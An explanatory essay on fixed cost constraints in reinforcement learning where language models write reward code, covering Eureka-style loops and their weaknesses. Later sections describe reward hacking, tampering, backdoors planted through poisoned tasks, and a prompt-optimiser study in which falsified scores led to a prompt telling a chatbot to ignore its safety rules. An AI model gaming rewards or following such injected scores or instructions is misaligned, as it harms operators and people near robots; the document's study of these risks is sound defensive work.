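# Fixed cost constraints in reinforcement learning with language-model-generated reward functions

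## Rewards, costs and limits: the background

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, a program called the reward function scores the result, and a training algorithm adjusts the machine's behaviour to raise later scores. Engineers have usually written the reward function by hand, but in some recent systems a language model writes it as code from a plain description of the task. A reward function written this way is a generated reward. It can be wrong by accident, or because someone steered it away from the operator's purpose, either through the text or feedback the model reads or by changing the reward itself. A reward steered in this way is a manipulated reward. A fixed cost constraint is a possible safeguard against both accidental errors and manipulation. It is a second score, for harm, with a ceiling that the operator sets and the language model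 cannot change.

### A robot arm and its reward

A robot arm in a restaurant kitchen, for example, might move clean glasses from a rack to a shelf while people work beside it. Time is divided into small steps, perhaps ten a second. At each step t, the arm's computer has a description of the situation, called the state s_t, which consists of the joint angles, the grip force and the camera's measurements of where the glasses are. The computer then issues an action a_t, which is a set of motor commands. The policy, π, is the rule that turns states into actions. It is usually a neural network and usually gives probabilities, so π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. After each action, the reward function returns a number r(s_t, a_t), for instance 1 when a glass comes to rest on the shelf and 0 otherwise. If the next state depends only on the present state and action, the system is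 a Markov decision process.

Training aims at the total over time, the discounted return:

J_R(π) = E_π[ Σ_t γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ]

Here E_π is the average over many runs of the policy π. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a glass shelved 100 steps from now counts about 37% as much as one shelved now. The training algorithm, or optimiser, changes the policy to increase J_R.

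The operator cares about more than J_R measures. They want whole, clean glasses on the shelf soon, and nobody hurt, but the reward only counts the times a camera registers a glass coming to rest. The reward matches the operator's aims for most ordinary behaviour, but not if the policy learns to take one glass down and put it back all day, earning 1 each time. Researchers call the number used in training the proxy reward and the operator's real aim the true reward. Reward hacking is when training on the proxy leads to poor results by the true reward.

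Many writers treat this as a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes this view and Pan and colleagues' classification of the mistakes behind bad proxies. A misweighted reward includes the right things in the wrong proportions, such as giving too much weight to speed relative to breakages. An ontological error replaces the intended quantity with a different one, such as counting camera detections instead of glasses safely stored. A scope error measures the right quantity over too small a region or time, for example by counting breakages on the shelf but not on the floor.

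*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. Two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains some π and π′ with J_1(π) < J_1(π′) and J_2(π) > J_2(π′), so that moving from π to π′ raises the expected return under the first reward and lowers it under the second. In the paper's example, a household robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the robot is rewarded only for the attic, it earns more proxy reward by cleaning the attic (proxy 1, true 1) than by cleaning the other two rooms (proxy 0, true 2). If it is rewarded for the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists, even though the proxy still omits the kitchen.

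That favourable result depends on the robot having only eight policies to choose from. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over all randomised policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. Practically every proxy is therefore hackable, so the label alone says little about how dangerous a proxy is. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes the same criticism, because hackability does not determine whether the policy that training actually produces does good or harm. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines hacking as optimising the proxy in a way that yields less true reward than some base policy would have earned. In its traffic example, the base policy is typical human driving and the proxy is average speed. Automated vehicles raise the average by blocking the on-ramps, so that the highway flows freely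 while the cars on the ramps stand still.

### The constrained problem

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a second signal to the first. Eitan Altman set out the theory in the 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, which had wider uses in view than robot safety: Routledge, its publisher, describes a single controller with several objectives, such as low delays and losses together with high throughput. Safety researchers took the framework over, and Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed it as the standard way to state safety requirements for learning machines. For the kitchen arm the problem reads:

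maximise J_R(π) over policies π, subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J_C(π) = E_π[ Σ_t γ^t c(s_t, a_t) ]

J_R(π) is the discounted return from before. The operator writes the cost function c, which might return 1 whenever the arm hits something with more than a chosen force and 0 otherwise. J_C(π) is the expected total cost of the policy, and d is the cost limit, which a person chooses before training. A CMDP can have several costs, each with its own limit.

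The discount shrinks late costs just as it shrinks late rewards, so with γ = 0.99 a knock at step 500 adds less than 0.01 to the total cost. An operator who wants d to mean "five knocks a shift" has to set γ to 1 for the cost and count knocks over runs of fixed length. The numbers below use both settings.

The policies that respect the limit form the feasible set. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) write this set as Π_C = {π : J_C(π) ≤ d} in *Constrained Policy Optimization*. The slack of a feasible policy is the part of the limit it leaves unused, d − J_C(π). If d is too low for any policy to meet, the feasible set is empty and the problem has no solution.

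Membership in Π_C depends on the cost function, the limit and how the kitchen responds to the arm's movements, but not on the reward r. Replacing r can change which policy is best, but the new best policy still comes from the same set. This is why a fixed constraint is useful when nobody fully trusts the reward. However, a cost limit normally leaves infinitely many policies to choose from, and the proxy and the true reward can still rank them differently. A policy trained on a wrong reward can therefore incur cost up to the limit doing things the operator never wanted.

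### Penalty, limit and per-step condition

Penalising collisions is different from constraining them, though people often use the terms interchangeably. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose training can find a brisk policy that shelves 30 glasses a shift with 8 collisions, and a careful one that shelves 20 with 2. It can also mix the two, using the brisk policy on half the shifts.

| Policy | Glasses | Knocks | Score at 1 per glass, minus 2 per knock | Score at 10 per glass, minus 2 per knock | Slack when d = 5 |
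|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brisk | 30 | 8 | 14 | 284 | over the limit by 3 |
| Careful | 20 | 2 | 16 | 196 | 3 |
| Even mix | 25 | 5 | 15 | 240 | 0 |

A penalty is a cost multiplied by a weight and subtracted from the reward. With a reward of 1 per glass and a weight of 2 per knock, the careful policy scores best, as the operator hoped. If the generated reward gives 10 per glass instead, the brisk policy easily scores best, even though the penalty is unchanged. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) illustrates the same weakness with a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fixed fine per collision. If the pay is high enough, reckless driving is profitable. Ray and colleagues also point out that the right weight cannot be worked out from the desired level of safety before training. A weight that is too small produces unsafe behaviour, and one that is too large may prevent the policy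 from learning the task.

By contrast, under a limit of d = 5 on expected total cost, the brisk policy is infeasible regardless of the reward per glass. The even mix is the best feasible option whether that reward is 1 or 10. Randomised solutions like this one are normal in CMDPs. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) credits Altman with showing that a CMDP with finitely many states and actions has an optimal policy that stays the same over time but may have to randomise.

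Part of the confusion comes from the algorithms, which commonly enforce a limit through a penalty whose weight, a Lagrange multiplier λ, changes during training. After each round, the algorithm replaces λ with λ + α(J_C(π) − d), where α is a small step size, and never lets it fall below zero. The weight rises when cost is above the limit and falls when cost is below it. In the example, the brisk and careful policies tie at λ = 5/3, because 30 − 8λ then equals 20 − 2λ. With a reward of 10 per glass, they tie at 50/3. The weight has to change with the reward because the operator has fixed the outcome. With an ordinary penalty, the operator fixes the weight instead, and the outcome can change with the reward.

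A limit on the expected total guarantees little about any single shift. Under the even mix, half the shifts end with 8 knocks. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Wachi, Shen and Sui, compares seven ways of writing a safety constraint. One of them requires the total to stay within the limit on every run, with probability 1, and the even mix would violate it.

A per-step condition requires c(s_t, a_t) ≤ b at every step t, for some bound b. In an example from *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) that also fits the kitchen arm, a robot holding a glass may let go only when the glass stands on a stable surface. Limiting the average over shifts would not work here, because a single release in mid-air breaks the glass. Other requirements limit a total rather than any single step. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata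 and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) mentions an electric car whose total energy use before reaching a charger must stay below what the battery holds.

A cumulative constraint can express a per-step condition when its limit is zero. *FISAR* (2020) does this by assigning a cost of 1 to every step that breaks the condition and 0 to every other step, summing the costs without discount, and setting the limit to zero. Because the cost is never negative, an average of zero means that violations have probability zero. A limit of 0.1, by contrast, permits one violation in every ten runs on average.

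A trained policy may only come close to meeting its limit, and Zhao and colleagues distinguish methods that satisfy a condition once training has converged from those that satisfy it throughout training. Engineers therefore often enforce per-step conditions with a safety filter, which checks each proposed action and replaces it if it would break the condition. *Physical AI* (2026) states that limits on expected cost cannot certify individual actions, and that a filter's guarantee lasts only while its model of the machine's motion is valid and the filter keeps running.

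### What makes a constraint fixed

The data in such a system flow along two paths. On the first, the language model turns the operator's task description into reward code. As the policy runs in a simulator or on the real robot, this code computes a reward from each state and action, and the optimiser uses the rewards to update the policy. In some systems the language model also receives a summary of the results and revises the code. On the second path, the operator's own cost function computes a cost from the simulator's state or the robot's sensor readings, and the optimiser receives this cost together with d. Reward and cost should be combined only in the optimiser. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) describes both paths. It says that language models can supply proxy rewards or reward code, while its own method uses a cost from the environment to define the constraint.

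A constraint is fixed if neither the language model nor its reward code can edit it or switch it off. This depends on who has write access to its parts. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) divides the machinery behind a reward into the implemented function, the mechanism that collects its sensor data and, often, a channel through which a user can update the function. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) lists the matching attacks: rewriting the function's source code, influencing the people whose feedback trains it, and manipulating its inputs. In both works the tamperer is the trained agent. With a generated reward, it may instead be a person who altered the text the language model reads. Because the cost has the same parts as the reward, the operator has to check who can write to each.

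If the generated reward code runs in the same program as the cost function, it may be able to overwrite the cost function or the variables that function reads. Running the two in separate processes, with the reward code working on a copy of the state, prevents this.

The limit needs the same protection as the cost code. It is often one number in a settings file, and changing it from 5 to 50 can disable the constraint without any change to the cost code. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) treats the cost function and the threshold together as the constraint and studies how to infer it from preferences during training, in which case whoever supplies the preferences in effect sets the constraint.

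Sensors are harder to secure. Someone who recalibrates the arm's force sensor can halve the recorded force of every blow. The policy may also find, by chance, movements that the sensor measures badly. In that second case, the constraint is still fixed in the strict sense because the language model has edited nothing, but it no longer limits the actual force of the blows, only the sensor readings.

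The training loop is the easiest part to overlook. It updates the multiplier, decides when a run ends and selects which trained policy to keep. If a language model makes that selection by reward alone, it may pick a policy that breaks the limit. If generated code can end a run early, cost has fewer steps in which to add up. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, the environment's cost defines the constraint, and a score from a vision–language model enters the multiplier update. The model cannot change the cost, but it has some influence on how heavily training penalizes it.

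A fixed constraint can still be wrong. Ray and colleagues consider the objection that people make mistakes in cost functions just as they do in rewards, so constraints only move the problem. They answer that a cost for striking a human stays relevant whatever the robot's task, whereas a reward for assembling one product may be useless for the next. This argument is especially strong when a language model writes a new reward for every task, because the operator can write one cost function carefully and reuse it. It does not address unmeasured harm, which is harm the cost function does not count. If the kitchen arm's cost counts only hard blows, a policy that leaves hairline cracks in every glass has a cost of zero, and lowering d will not change that.

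## Eureka: a language model that writes and revises reward code

How much an operator needs a fixed constraint depends on how far they can trust the reward used with it. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) had the language model GPT-4 write reward functions in batches, trained a policy with each one, and gave GPT-4 the results so that it could write better ones. Neither Eureka nor the later systems that built on it, from DrEureka in 2024 to a quadruped pipeline of September 2026, had a cost function or a cost limit, so their results are evidence about generated rewards only.

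### The loop

A person gives Eureka a simulator, a task description and a task score, F, which grades a finished policy. In one task, a robot arm must open a cabinet door, and F is 1 if the door has moved far enough and 0 if not. F would work poorly as the training reward here, because an arm that starts with random movements almost never opens the door. Nearly every attempt would score 0, so the optimiser would have almost no information about which movements to reinforce. The generated reward gives partial credit, for instance for moving the gripper closer to the handle. Eureka searches for the reward code R that maximises F(A(R)), where A(R) is the policy that training with R produces.

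The search proceeds in rounds:

1. A script copies the part of the simulator's source code that defines the state and action variables, such as joint positions and the rotation of an object. It leaves out any reward code already there. The copied code goes into a prompt together with the task description and some general advice on writing rewards.
2. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions independently of one another. Some crash, but in every environment that Ma and colleagues tried, at least one of the first 16 ran.
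3. The simulator trains a new policy with each working reward function, using a standard reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO.
4. F grades the policies, and Eureka keeps the reward function whose policy scored highest.
5. A program summarises that policy's training in text. The summary, which Ma and colleagues call reward reflection, lists the value of each term of the reward at intervals during training, along with F and the length of the runs. GPT-4 receives it with the winning code and some rules of thumb: start again if success stays near zero, rescale or drop a term that barely changes, and shrink a term that dwarfs the others. It then writes 16 new versions.

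Ma and colleagues did five runs of five rounds each per environment, generating up to 400 reward functions. GPT-4 receives only the latest winning reward function and its statistics, not the full history. Each run took less than a day on one machine with eight graphics processors and needed no human intervention.

### One reward function, line by line

One of the tasks is to make a simulated humanoid run as fast as possible. F is its speed towards a target. In the second round of one run, GPT-4 wrote a reward that comes down to the following, with simplified names and for a single robot:

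```python
def compute_reward(state):
    speed = state.forward_velocity
    height = state.torso_height
    speed_term = exp(speed / 1.0)
    posture_term = exp(height / 1.0)
    total = speed_term + posture_term
    return total, {"speed": speed_term, "posture": posture_term}
```

The function reads the robot's forward speed, in metres per second, and its torso height, in metres. It applies the exponential function, `exp`, to each, so the speed term is about 2.7 at 1 metre per second and 148 at 5. The posture term is meant to keep the robot upright. Each term has a temperature, set to 1.0, and a higher temperature flattens the curve. The last line returns the sum, which the optimiser tries to increase, and the two separate terms, which Eureka records for its summary.

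That summary showed that the reward was unbalanced: during training, the speed term rose from about 1 to 204, while the posture term stayed between 3.0 and 3.3. GPT-4 raised the speed temperature to 5 and the posture temperature to 10, and added a third term that penalises large motor commands. For a robot running at 5.3 metres per second with its torso at 1.2 metres, a small gain in speed had increased the reward about 60 times as much as the same numerical gain in height; the revision reduced this ratio to about 5. F rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

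Other mistakes survive selection. In a task where a robot hand turns an object to a target orientation, GPT-4 added what it described as a penalty for spinning the object too fast. But once the spin passes a threshold of 5, the penalty is exp(−10 × (spin − 5)), which shrinks as the spin increases. It is close to 1 just past the threshold, 0.37 at a spin of 5.1 and 0.007 at 5.5, so an object that spins fast enough avoids the penalty almost entirely. Anyone who read only GPT-4's explanation would think the reward discouraged fast spinning. F rose from 9.29 to 10.43 despite this error, so Eureka kept the faulty term.

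### The 2023 results

Ma and colleagues compared Eureka's rewards with expert rewards, written by the researchers who had designed the tasks, in 29 simulated environments with ten kinds of robot. They reported that Eureka's rewards outperformed the experts' on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The 83% seems to include ties, because it corresponds to 24 tasks that the paper elsewhere describes as ones where Eureka matched or exceeded the expert reward. The normalised score is 0 for training directly on F and 1 for the expert reward. Ma and colleagues capped it at 3 for each task because a few results were extreme, including one reward for the cabinet task that scored almost 12.

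Further experiments tested what the parts of the loop contribute. When GPT-4 received only F, without the other training statistics, the normalised score fell by an average of 28.6% over nine of the tasks, and it fell further on the complicated robots. Writing 32 reward functions at once gave worse results than writing two rounds of 16, so the revisions helped.

The comparison with experts was biased both for and against Eureka. Eureka trained with settings that suited the expert rewards, which put it at a disadvantage. But it also selected among hundreds of candidates using the same F that later graded the result, and the headline figures take the best of the five runs. Later work found that typical runs did much worse than these figures suggest.

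A person's comments can also replace the summary as feedback. In one experiment, Eureka revised the humanoid's reward several times using only plain comments on how the robot ran. A large majority of the 20 students who compared videos preferred the resulting gait to the one from Eureka's best automatic reward, although the gait they preferred was slower. Eureka can also start from a hand-written reward. In a task that involves pouring from a kettle, one revision of the human reward raised the success rate from 11% to 91%.

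Two other systems from 2023 divide the work differently. In Language to Rewards, as Ma and colleagues describe it, one language model fills in a template about the desired motion, and a second turns the completed template into calls to reward functions that engineers have already written. Text2Reward generates the reward code itself from the user's text and the environment's source code, and relies on continuing human feedback for revisions, according to *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025).

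### DrEureka: asking for safety in the prompt

Eureka keeps whichever reward functions raise F in the simulator, which is a poor way to choose a policy for real hardware. In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) point out that a policy can often score higher in simulation by overworking the motors, so the search tends to favour reward functions without safety terms. They therefore add a safety instruction to the task description. For the Go1, a small four-legged robot, the prompt specifies a run at 2 metres per second. It also states that the policy will control a real robot and should keep the torso level at a height of about 0.34 metres, move the legs smoothly and stay clear of the joints' limits.

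GPT-4 turned this into a reward with five factors multiplied together. Four depend on speed, torso height, orientation and the smoothness of successive commands. The fifth is 0 if any joint passes its limit and 1 otherwise. DrEureka also has GPT-4 choose how widely to vary friction, weight and other physical properties in the simulator. This variation, called domain randomisation, is meant to help the policy cope with real conditions that differ slightly from the simulation.

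On a 5-metre track, the best DrEureka policy ran at 1.83 metres per second, against 1.32 for a policy trained with a human-designed reward and randomisation. A policy from plain Eureka, with neither the safety instruction nor the randomisation, did not walk. A policy trained with the DrEureka reward but without randomisation reached 1.21, so a good part of the improvement over plain Eureka seems to come from the reward. However, that comparison appears to rest on one generated reward of each kind, and a second attempt might have given a different result.

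None of this amounts to a fixed constraint, because nothing in the system adds up the violations and compares the total with a limit d. The joint-limit factor resembles a per-step condition, since a violation removes the whole reward for that step, but a policy that commits violations can still earn more overall. Suppose a careful gait earns 0.8 per step and never passes a joint limit, while a rougher one passes a limit on one step in ten and earns 0.95 on the rest. The rougher gait averages 0.855 per step, so training will favor it.

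GPT-4 also decides what form the safety terms take, and it can change them in any round. In another DrEureka task, the Go1 balances on a yoga ball. The penalty for jerky movement had a weight of 0.1 in one draft of the reward and 1.0 in the final version. That edit strengthened the penalty, but GPT-4 could just as easily have weakened or deleted it. The score used to select the winning reward would not have shown the loss, because it measures only how long the robot stays up in this task and only speed in the running task.

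The safety instruction is also in the same text as the task, so anyone who can edit that text can remove the instruction. The reward code will then probably lose its safety terms, but a fixed constraint would not change.

### Judging policies by video

F can also fail to measure how a robot reaches its goal. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated humanoid that was supposed to walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it gently to a target. Trained with a reward from Eureka, the humanoid threw the package there. This counted as success because the benchmark only checks whether the package arrives. The training statistics didn't reveal the problem either, since they contain numbers and no description of the movement.

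The Reward Design Agent, developed at Meta and published in June 2026, adds video-based evaluation of the robot's behavior. GPT-5 splits the instruction into subtasks and writes reward code with a term for each. After training, it reviews videos of every policy, scores each subtask from 0 to 1, and explains the score. The reward with the highest average score advances to the next round, and the explanations guide the revision.

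In one round of the package task, the humanoid leaned its torso against the box instead of using its hands. GPT-5 scored the hand-contact subtask 0.5 and noted that the contact was weak. It then multiplied the reward for moving the box forward by the lower of the two hands' contact values, so pushing without both hands earned nothing. By the second round the box reached the target every time, but alignment, a rating of how well the videos match the instruction, rose from 0.30 to 0.68 over the five rounds. Eureka's alignment on this task was 0.28.

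On 12 tabletop tasks, the Reward Design Agent did slightly better than Eureka, with an alignment of 0.95 against 0.87 and a success rate of 90% against 87%. On four humanoid tasks, its advantage in alignment was much larger, 0.70 against 0.47, but its success rate of 42% was slightly below Eureka's. In tests on two of the tasks, most of the gain came from video analysis, which raised alignment from 0.35 to 0.82 when added to a version of Eureka that reuses its best policy from round to round.

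Another language model, GPT-4.1, supplied the alignment ratings, so these figures measure one model's visual judgement against another's. Some harms are also hard to see in a video, which may show that both hands are on the box but not how hard they press. GPT-5 now both writes the reward and chooses the winner, so the operator's score is no longer part of the selection.

### Doing without a human-written score

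LEARN-Opt, which Cardenoso and Caarls published in November 2025, needs neither a score nor source code from the operator. It starts from a plain-language description of the system and the task. One language-model agent writes candidate reward functions, while others propose ways to measure performance and turn them into code. Three of the resulting programs then vote on the best reward function. Each run has five rounds of eight candidates.

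Cardenoso and Caarls ran both LEARN-Opt and Eureka in full ten times on each of five tasks, using the small model GPT-4.1-nano. They tested each final reward by training new policies with four new random seeds, and graded those policies with measures they had written themselves.

| Task and measure | Original reward | Eureka, mean of ten | Eureka, best of ten | LEARN-Opt, mean of ten | LEARN-Opt, best of ten |
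|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole: error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 5.02 | 4.52 | 5.59 | 3.40 |
| Quadcopter: distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| Four-legged "ant": speed (higher is better) | 7.04 | 5.55 | 7.82 | 5.30 | 8.07 |
| Humanoid: speed (higher is better) | 5.79 | 3.99 | 5.90 | 4.46 | 5.42 |
| Cabinet: share of steps with drawer open (higher is better) | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.52 |

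For both systems, the average final reward was worse than the simulator's original reward on all five tasks. The best of ten final rewards beat the original on four of the five, though some of those differences are within the margin of error. A stronger language model might well narrow the gap, but a single run of such a pipeline can't be relied on to produce a reward as good as a hand-written one.

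Keeping the best of ten LEARN-Opt runs requires a way to decide which is best. Cardenoso and Caarls used their own measures, so the final selection depended on a human-written score. They also tried a version of LEARN-Opt that uses those measures throughout. On the ant task, this version raised the mean speed from 5.30 to 7.01, about the same as with the original reward.

### Formulas in place of reward code

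*From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion* (Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues, September 2026) lets the language model write only the form of a condition, leaving the number blank. GPT-5.5 and Qwen 3.6 separately propose formulas in signal temporal logic, a language for stating what must hold over a stretch of time. A formula might require the robot's centre of mass to stay above some height z_min throughout the last H time steps.

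The numbers come from recordings of expert policies, with 50 recordings of 500 steps for each of three speed ranges. For example, z_min is set to a low value of the height in those recordings. The pipeline also uses the recordings to discard any formula whose median robustness on them is negative, because the experts themselves violate such a formula more than half the time. Robustness is the smallest margin by which the robot meets the formula's condition during the window. If a joint motor may exert at most 18 newton-metres, the robustness is 3 when the highest torque in the window is 15, and −2 when it is 20.

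The surviving formulas fall into groups for safety, for following speed commands and for the pattern of footfalls. The reward is

r_t = w_safe tanh(μ_safe) + w_track tanh(μ_track) + w_pattern tanh(μ_pattern)

where each μ combines the robustness values of one group, with most weight on the lowest, and tanh squeezes the result into the range from −1 to 1. The torque condition looks like a hard limit when written as a formula, but here it is one part of a weighted sum. The safety group can lower the reward by at most 2w_safe per step, and better speed tracking can make up for some or all of that. This differs from systems in which a language model writes an actual constraint.

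Atasever and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot, Google's Barkour, and tested it at nine speeds from 0.3 to 2.1 metres per second. When the prompt prescribed a gait for each speed range, the policy trained on Qwen's formulas stayed upright and held the commanded speed in every test, but used the wrong gait at all five speeds up to 1.3. The policy trained on GPT-5.5's formulas used the right gait at those speeds, but failed to hold the commanded speed at 1.9 and above. A policy trained on a reward written directly as code, in the style of Text2Reward, fell in every test at 1.9 and above. The policy trained on formulas that the researchers wrote by hand succeeded at every speed with the right gait.

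The ranking changed when no gait was prescribed. GPT-5.5's formulas and the Text2Reward-style code both succeeded at every speed, while the policy trained on Qwen's formulas fell in every test at 1.6 metres per second and above. Even at 0.3 metres per second, the successful policies made the robot bounce along with rapid leg movements, as if it were running fast, and the scores did not reflect this flaw. All of these tests were in simulation.

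The expert filter is useful because it rejects bad formulas before training starts, but it can only reject formulas that the experts contradict. If the language model never proposes a condition on how hard the feet strike the ground, the filter won't detect the omission.

### Every input that shapes the reward

A generated reward depends on much more than the sentence that describes the task. Each of the following inputs can introduce a mistake, or give someone a way to tamper with the reward:

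- Task text: in DrEureka this contains the safety instruction as well as the goal, so a single edit can change both.
- Environment code, or the written description that replaces it in LEARN-Opt: this determines which quantities the reward can use. Cardenoso and Caarls attribute Eureka's poor results on the cabinet task to a gap between the objective and the code it received.
- General instructions for writing and revising rewards: these are the same for every task, so an error here affects every reward.
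- Scores: F, a rating of a video or a measure written by a language model decides which reward survives. Harm that the score leaves out has no effect on the choice.
- Training statistics: these steer each revision, and very different behaviours can produce similar numbers.
- Videos: in the Reward Design Agent they influence both the selection and the revision, and they show only what a camera can see.
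- Human feedback: comments go almost directly into the next version of the code, and a hand-written starting reward passes on its own mistakes.
- Expert recordings: in the temporal-logic pipeline they set the thresholds and decide which formulas survive, so altered recordings would shift both.
- The language model itself: GPT-5.5 and Qwen 3.6 received the same prompts, and their formulas failed at different speeds and in different ways.

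## Tampering with feedback and rewards: what has been shown

A generated reward can work against the operator because the language model made a mistake or because someone manipulated the reward. GPT-4 made such a mistake with the spin penalty that shrank as the spin increased. Manipulation can happen in three ways. Someone can poison the text the model reads, such as the task description or a user's comments. Someone can poison the scores, so that the model receives a false report of how well a reward worked and revises the code in the wrong direction. Or someone can change the reward without involving the language model, by editing the finished code or altering the numbers it returns during training.

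For the kitchen arm, poisoned text might be a gripper manual that recommends fast, hard placement. A poisoned score might come from a camera service that reports broken glasses as safely shelved. A direct change might be one altered line in the reward file.

Researchers have measured accidental errors in generated rewards. They have also studied direct changes to rewards for years, but mostly with hand-written rewards. The tests of poisoned text and poisoned scores come from related systems, in which a language model writes something other than a reward.

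### Mistakes without an attacker

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 write extra rewards for partial progress in small grid worlds. In one, the agent has to get past lava to reach a goal. It succeeded 64.4% of the time without the extra rewards and 38.2% with them, although results varied widely between training runs. Up to three rounds of revision raised the success rate to 54.4%, still lower than without the extra rewards. On a harder task with a key and a locked door, the agent succeeded 97.6% of the time with the revised rewards and 2.3% without them.

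Two faults recurred. In reward flooding, the agent collects so much from intermediate bonuses that it has little incentive to finish the task. In the other, the reward code gets the meaning of an action or variable wrong. Wang and colleagues' automatic check flags a reward as suspicious when the average reward is above 0.5 but the agent succeeds less than 20% of the time. The check would probably catch many manipulated rewards too, provided nobody has falsified the success rate.

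It is less clear that the revisions themselves fixed the faults. When the first prompt already contained the warnings about common faults, revising showed no statistically reliable benefit in any of six comparisons across three language models and two tasks.

Accidental faults also make deliberate tampering harder to recognize, because a bonus that the agent can collect repeatedly looks the same in the code whether the model wrote it by mistake or an attacker planted it.

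### Poisoned text

*Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks* (2024) showed that poisoned material in a language model's context can lead it to write robot programs with hidden defects. In *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics*, Huang, V B and colleagues (2026) survey a wider range of attacks on robots whose plans come from a language model. They note that crude attacks often fail because the resulting plan contains logical errors or calls functions that don't exist. Such attacks may succeed more often against a reward-writing loop, since it discards code that crashes and tries again.

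Huang and colleagues also point out that the danger of a command depends on the situation. "Move forward" is safe in an open space but disastrous near a cliff, so a filter for harmful wording will miss the danger. Such a filter will also miss the danger of a reward for speed, which depends on the situation too.

In *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor* (November 2026), Lin, Wu and colleagues tested whether poisoned tasks can corrupt the "skills" that agents write from experience, which are instructions for their own future tasks. The attacker could add tasks but could not edit the skills or the records behind them. The attacker aimed to create a backdoor, meaning behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.

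A simple method that adjusted the poisoned tasks according to the final outcome produced the planted behaviour in an average of 28.8% of triggered tasks across eight settings, and never produced it in three of them. Lin and colleagues report that their own method, which diagnoses where each attempt fails, does substantially better. Some attempts failed because the system left the malicious rule out of its skills, others because the agent didn't load the relevant skill or didn't follow it. Poisoned text in a reward-writing loop would similarly have to influence the code, get through the selection of the best reward, and then change what the policy learns.

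### Poisoned scores

The clearest evidence on false scores comes from prompt optimisers, programs in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a chatbot's standing instructions, or system prompt, using scores for the chatbot's answers. *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* (Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compared poisoned queries with poisoned scores. The October 2025 preprint contained most of the results, and the published version (EACL conference, March 2026) added a test with GPT-5.1.

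The chatbot's initial system prompt was an instruction to be a helpful assistant. In each of 50 steps, the chatbot answered ten queries, a separate reward model scored the answers for helpfulness, and the optimiser rewrote the system prompt to raise the score. GPT-4.1 served as both chatbot and optimiser. The queries came from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, with 100 for training and 300 for testing. Attack success is the share of test requests that the chatbot answered harmfully. The table gives the highest attack success during optimisation minus the starting value. The starting value was 0.07 or 0.08 with GPT-4.1 and 0.01 with GPT-5.1.

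| Condition | Rise in attack success |
|---|---|
| Harmful queries, honest helpfulness scores | −0.02 |
| Harmful queries, honest scores for correctness | 0.18 |
| Harmfulness scores passed off as helpfulness scores | 0.48 |
| Harmfulness scores, with a different optimiser | 0.45 |
| Harmfulness scores, with GPT-5.1 | 0.24 |
| False scores written into the queries | 0.23 |
| False scores in the queries, with scoring for correctness | 0.48 |
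| False scores in the queries, with only 10% of queries from HarmBench | 0.10 |
| False scores in the queries, with each query clearly marked off | 0.07 |

Harmful queries alone did no damage while the scores measured helpfulness. After the first batch, the optimiser added safety rules to the prompt, although its instructions mentioned only helpfulness. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the helpfulness scores with harmfulness scores, the optimiser pursued higher harmfulness scores, and the chatbot gave harmful answers to as many as 54% of the test requests. One of the resulting prompts included an instruction for the chatbot to ignore its internal safety rules.

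False scores therefore did much more damage than poisoned queries, but a poisoned query can also contain false scores. In four of the conditions, the attacker had no access to the scoring system and wrote made-up scores into the text of the queries, and the optimiser apparently treated these scores as real. Marking where each query began and ended removed most of the effect. Scores that have not been tampered with can also do harm if they measure the wrong thing, as the correctness result shows.

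Zhao and colleagues ran each condition once, so small differences between rows mean little. The measure also uses the worst of 50 steps, not the optimiser's final prompt. The gap between −0.02 and 0.48 is still hard to attribute to chance, particularly because a second optimiser produced almost the same rise.

### From prompt optimisers to Eureka

Eureka's loop has the same structure, except that the language model writes reward code instead of a system prompt, and the scores rate a trained policy instead of the chatbot's answers. The model revises the code after receiving the scores. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) describes this cycle as common to several reward-writing systems. The similarity suggests that false scores could steer generated rewards as well, but nobody seems to have published a direct test in which an attacker falsifies the scores in Eureka or a similar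 system.

Eureka could be more vulnerable than a prompt optimiser. A false task score F would corrupt both the choice of the winning reward and its revision. As Cardenoso and Caarls observe, Eureka cannot define good performance for itself, so it has no independent standard to check F against. The safety rules in Zhao and colleagues' first condition appeared because the requests were recognisably harmful, but a number that favours harder gripping contains much less that a language model could recognise as harmful.

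However, the training statistics in Eureka's summary could contradict a false F. Errors also have less time to build up over five rounds than over 50 steps.

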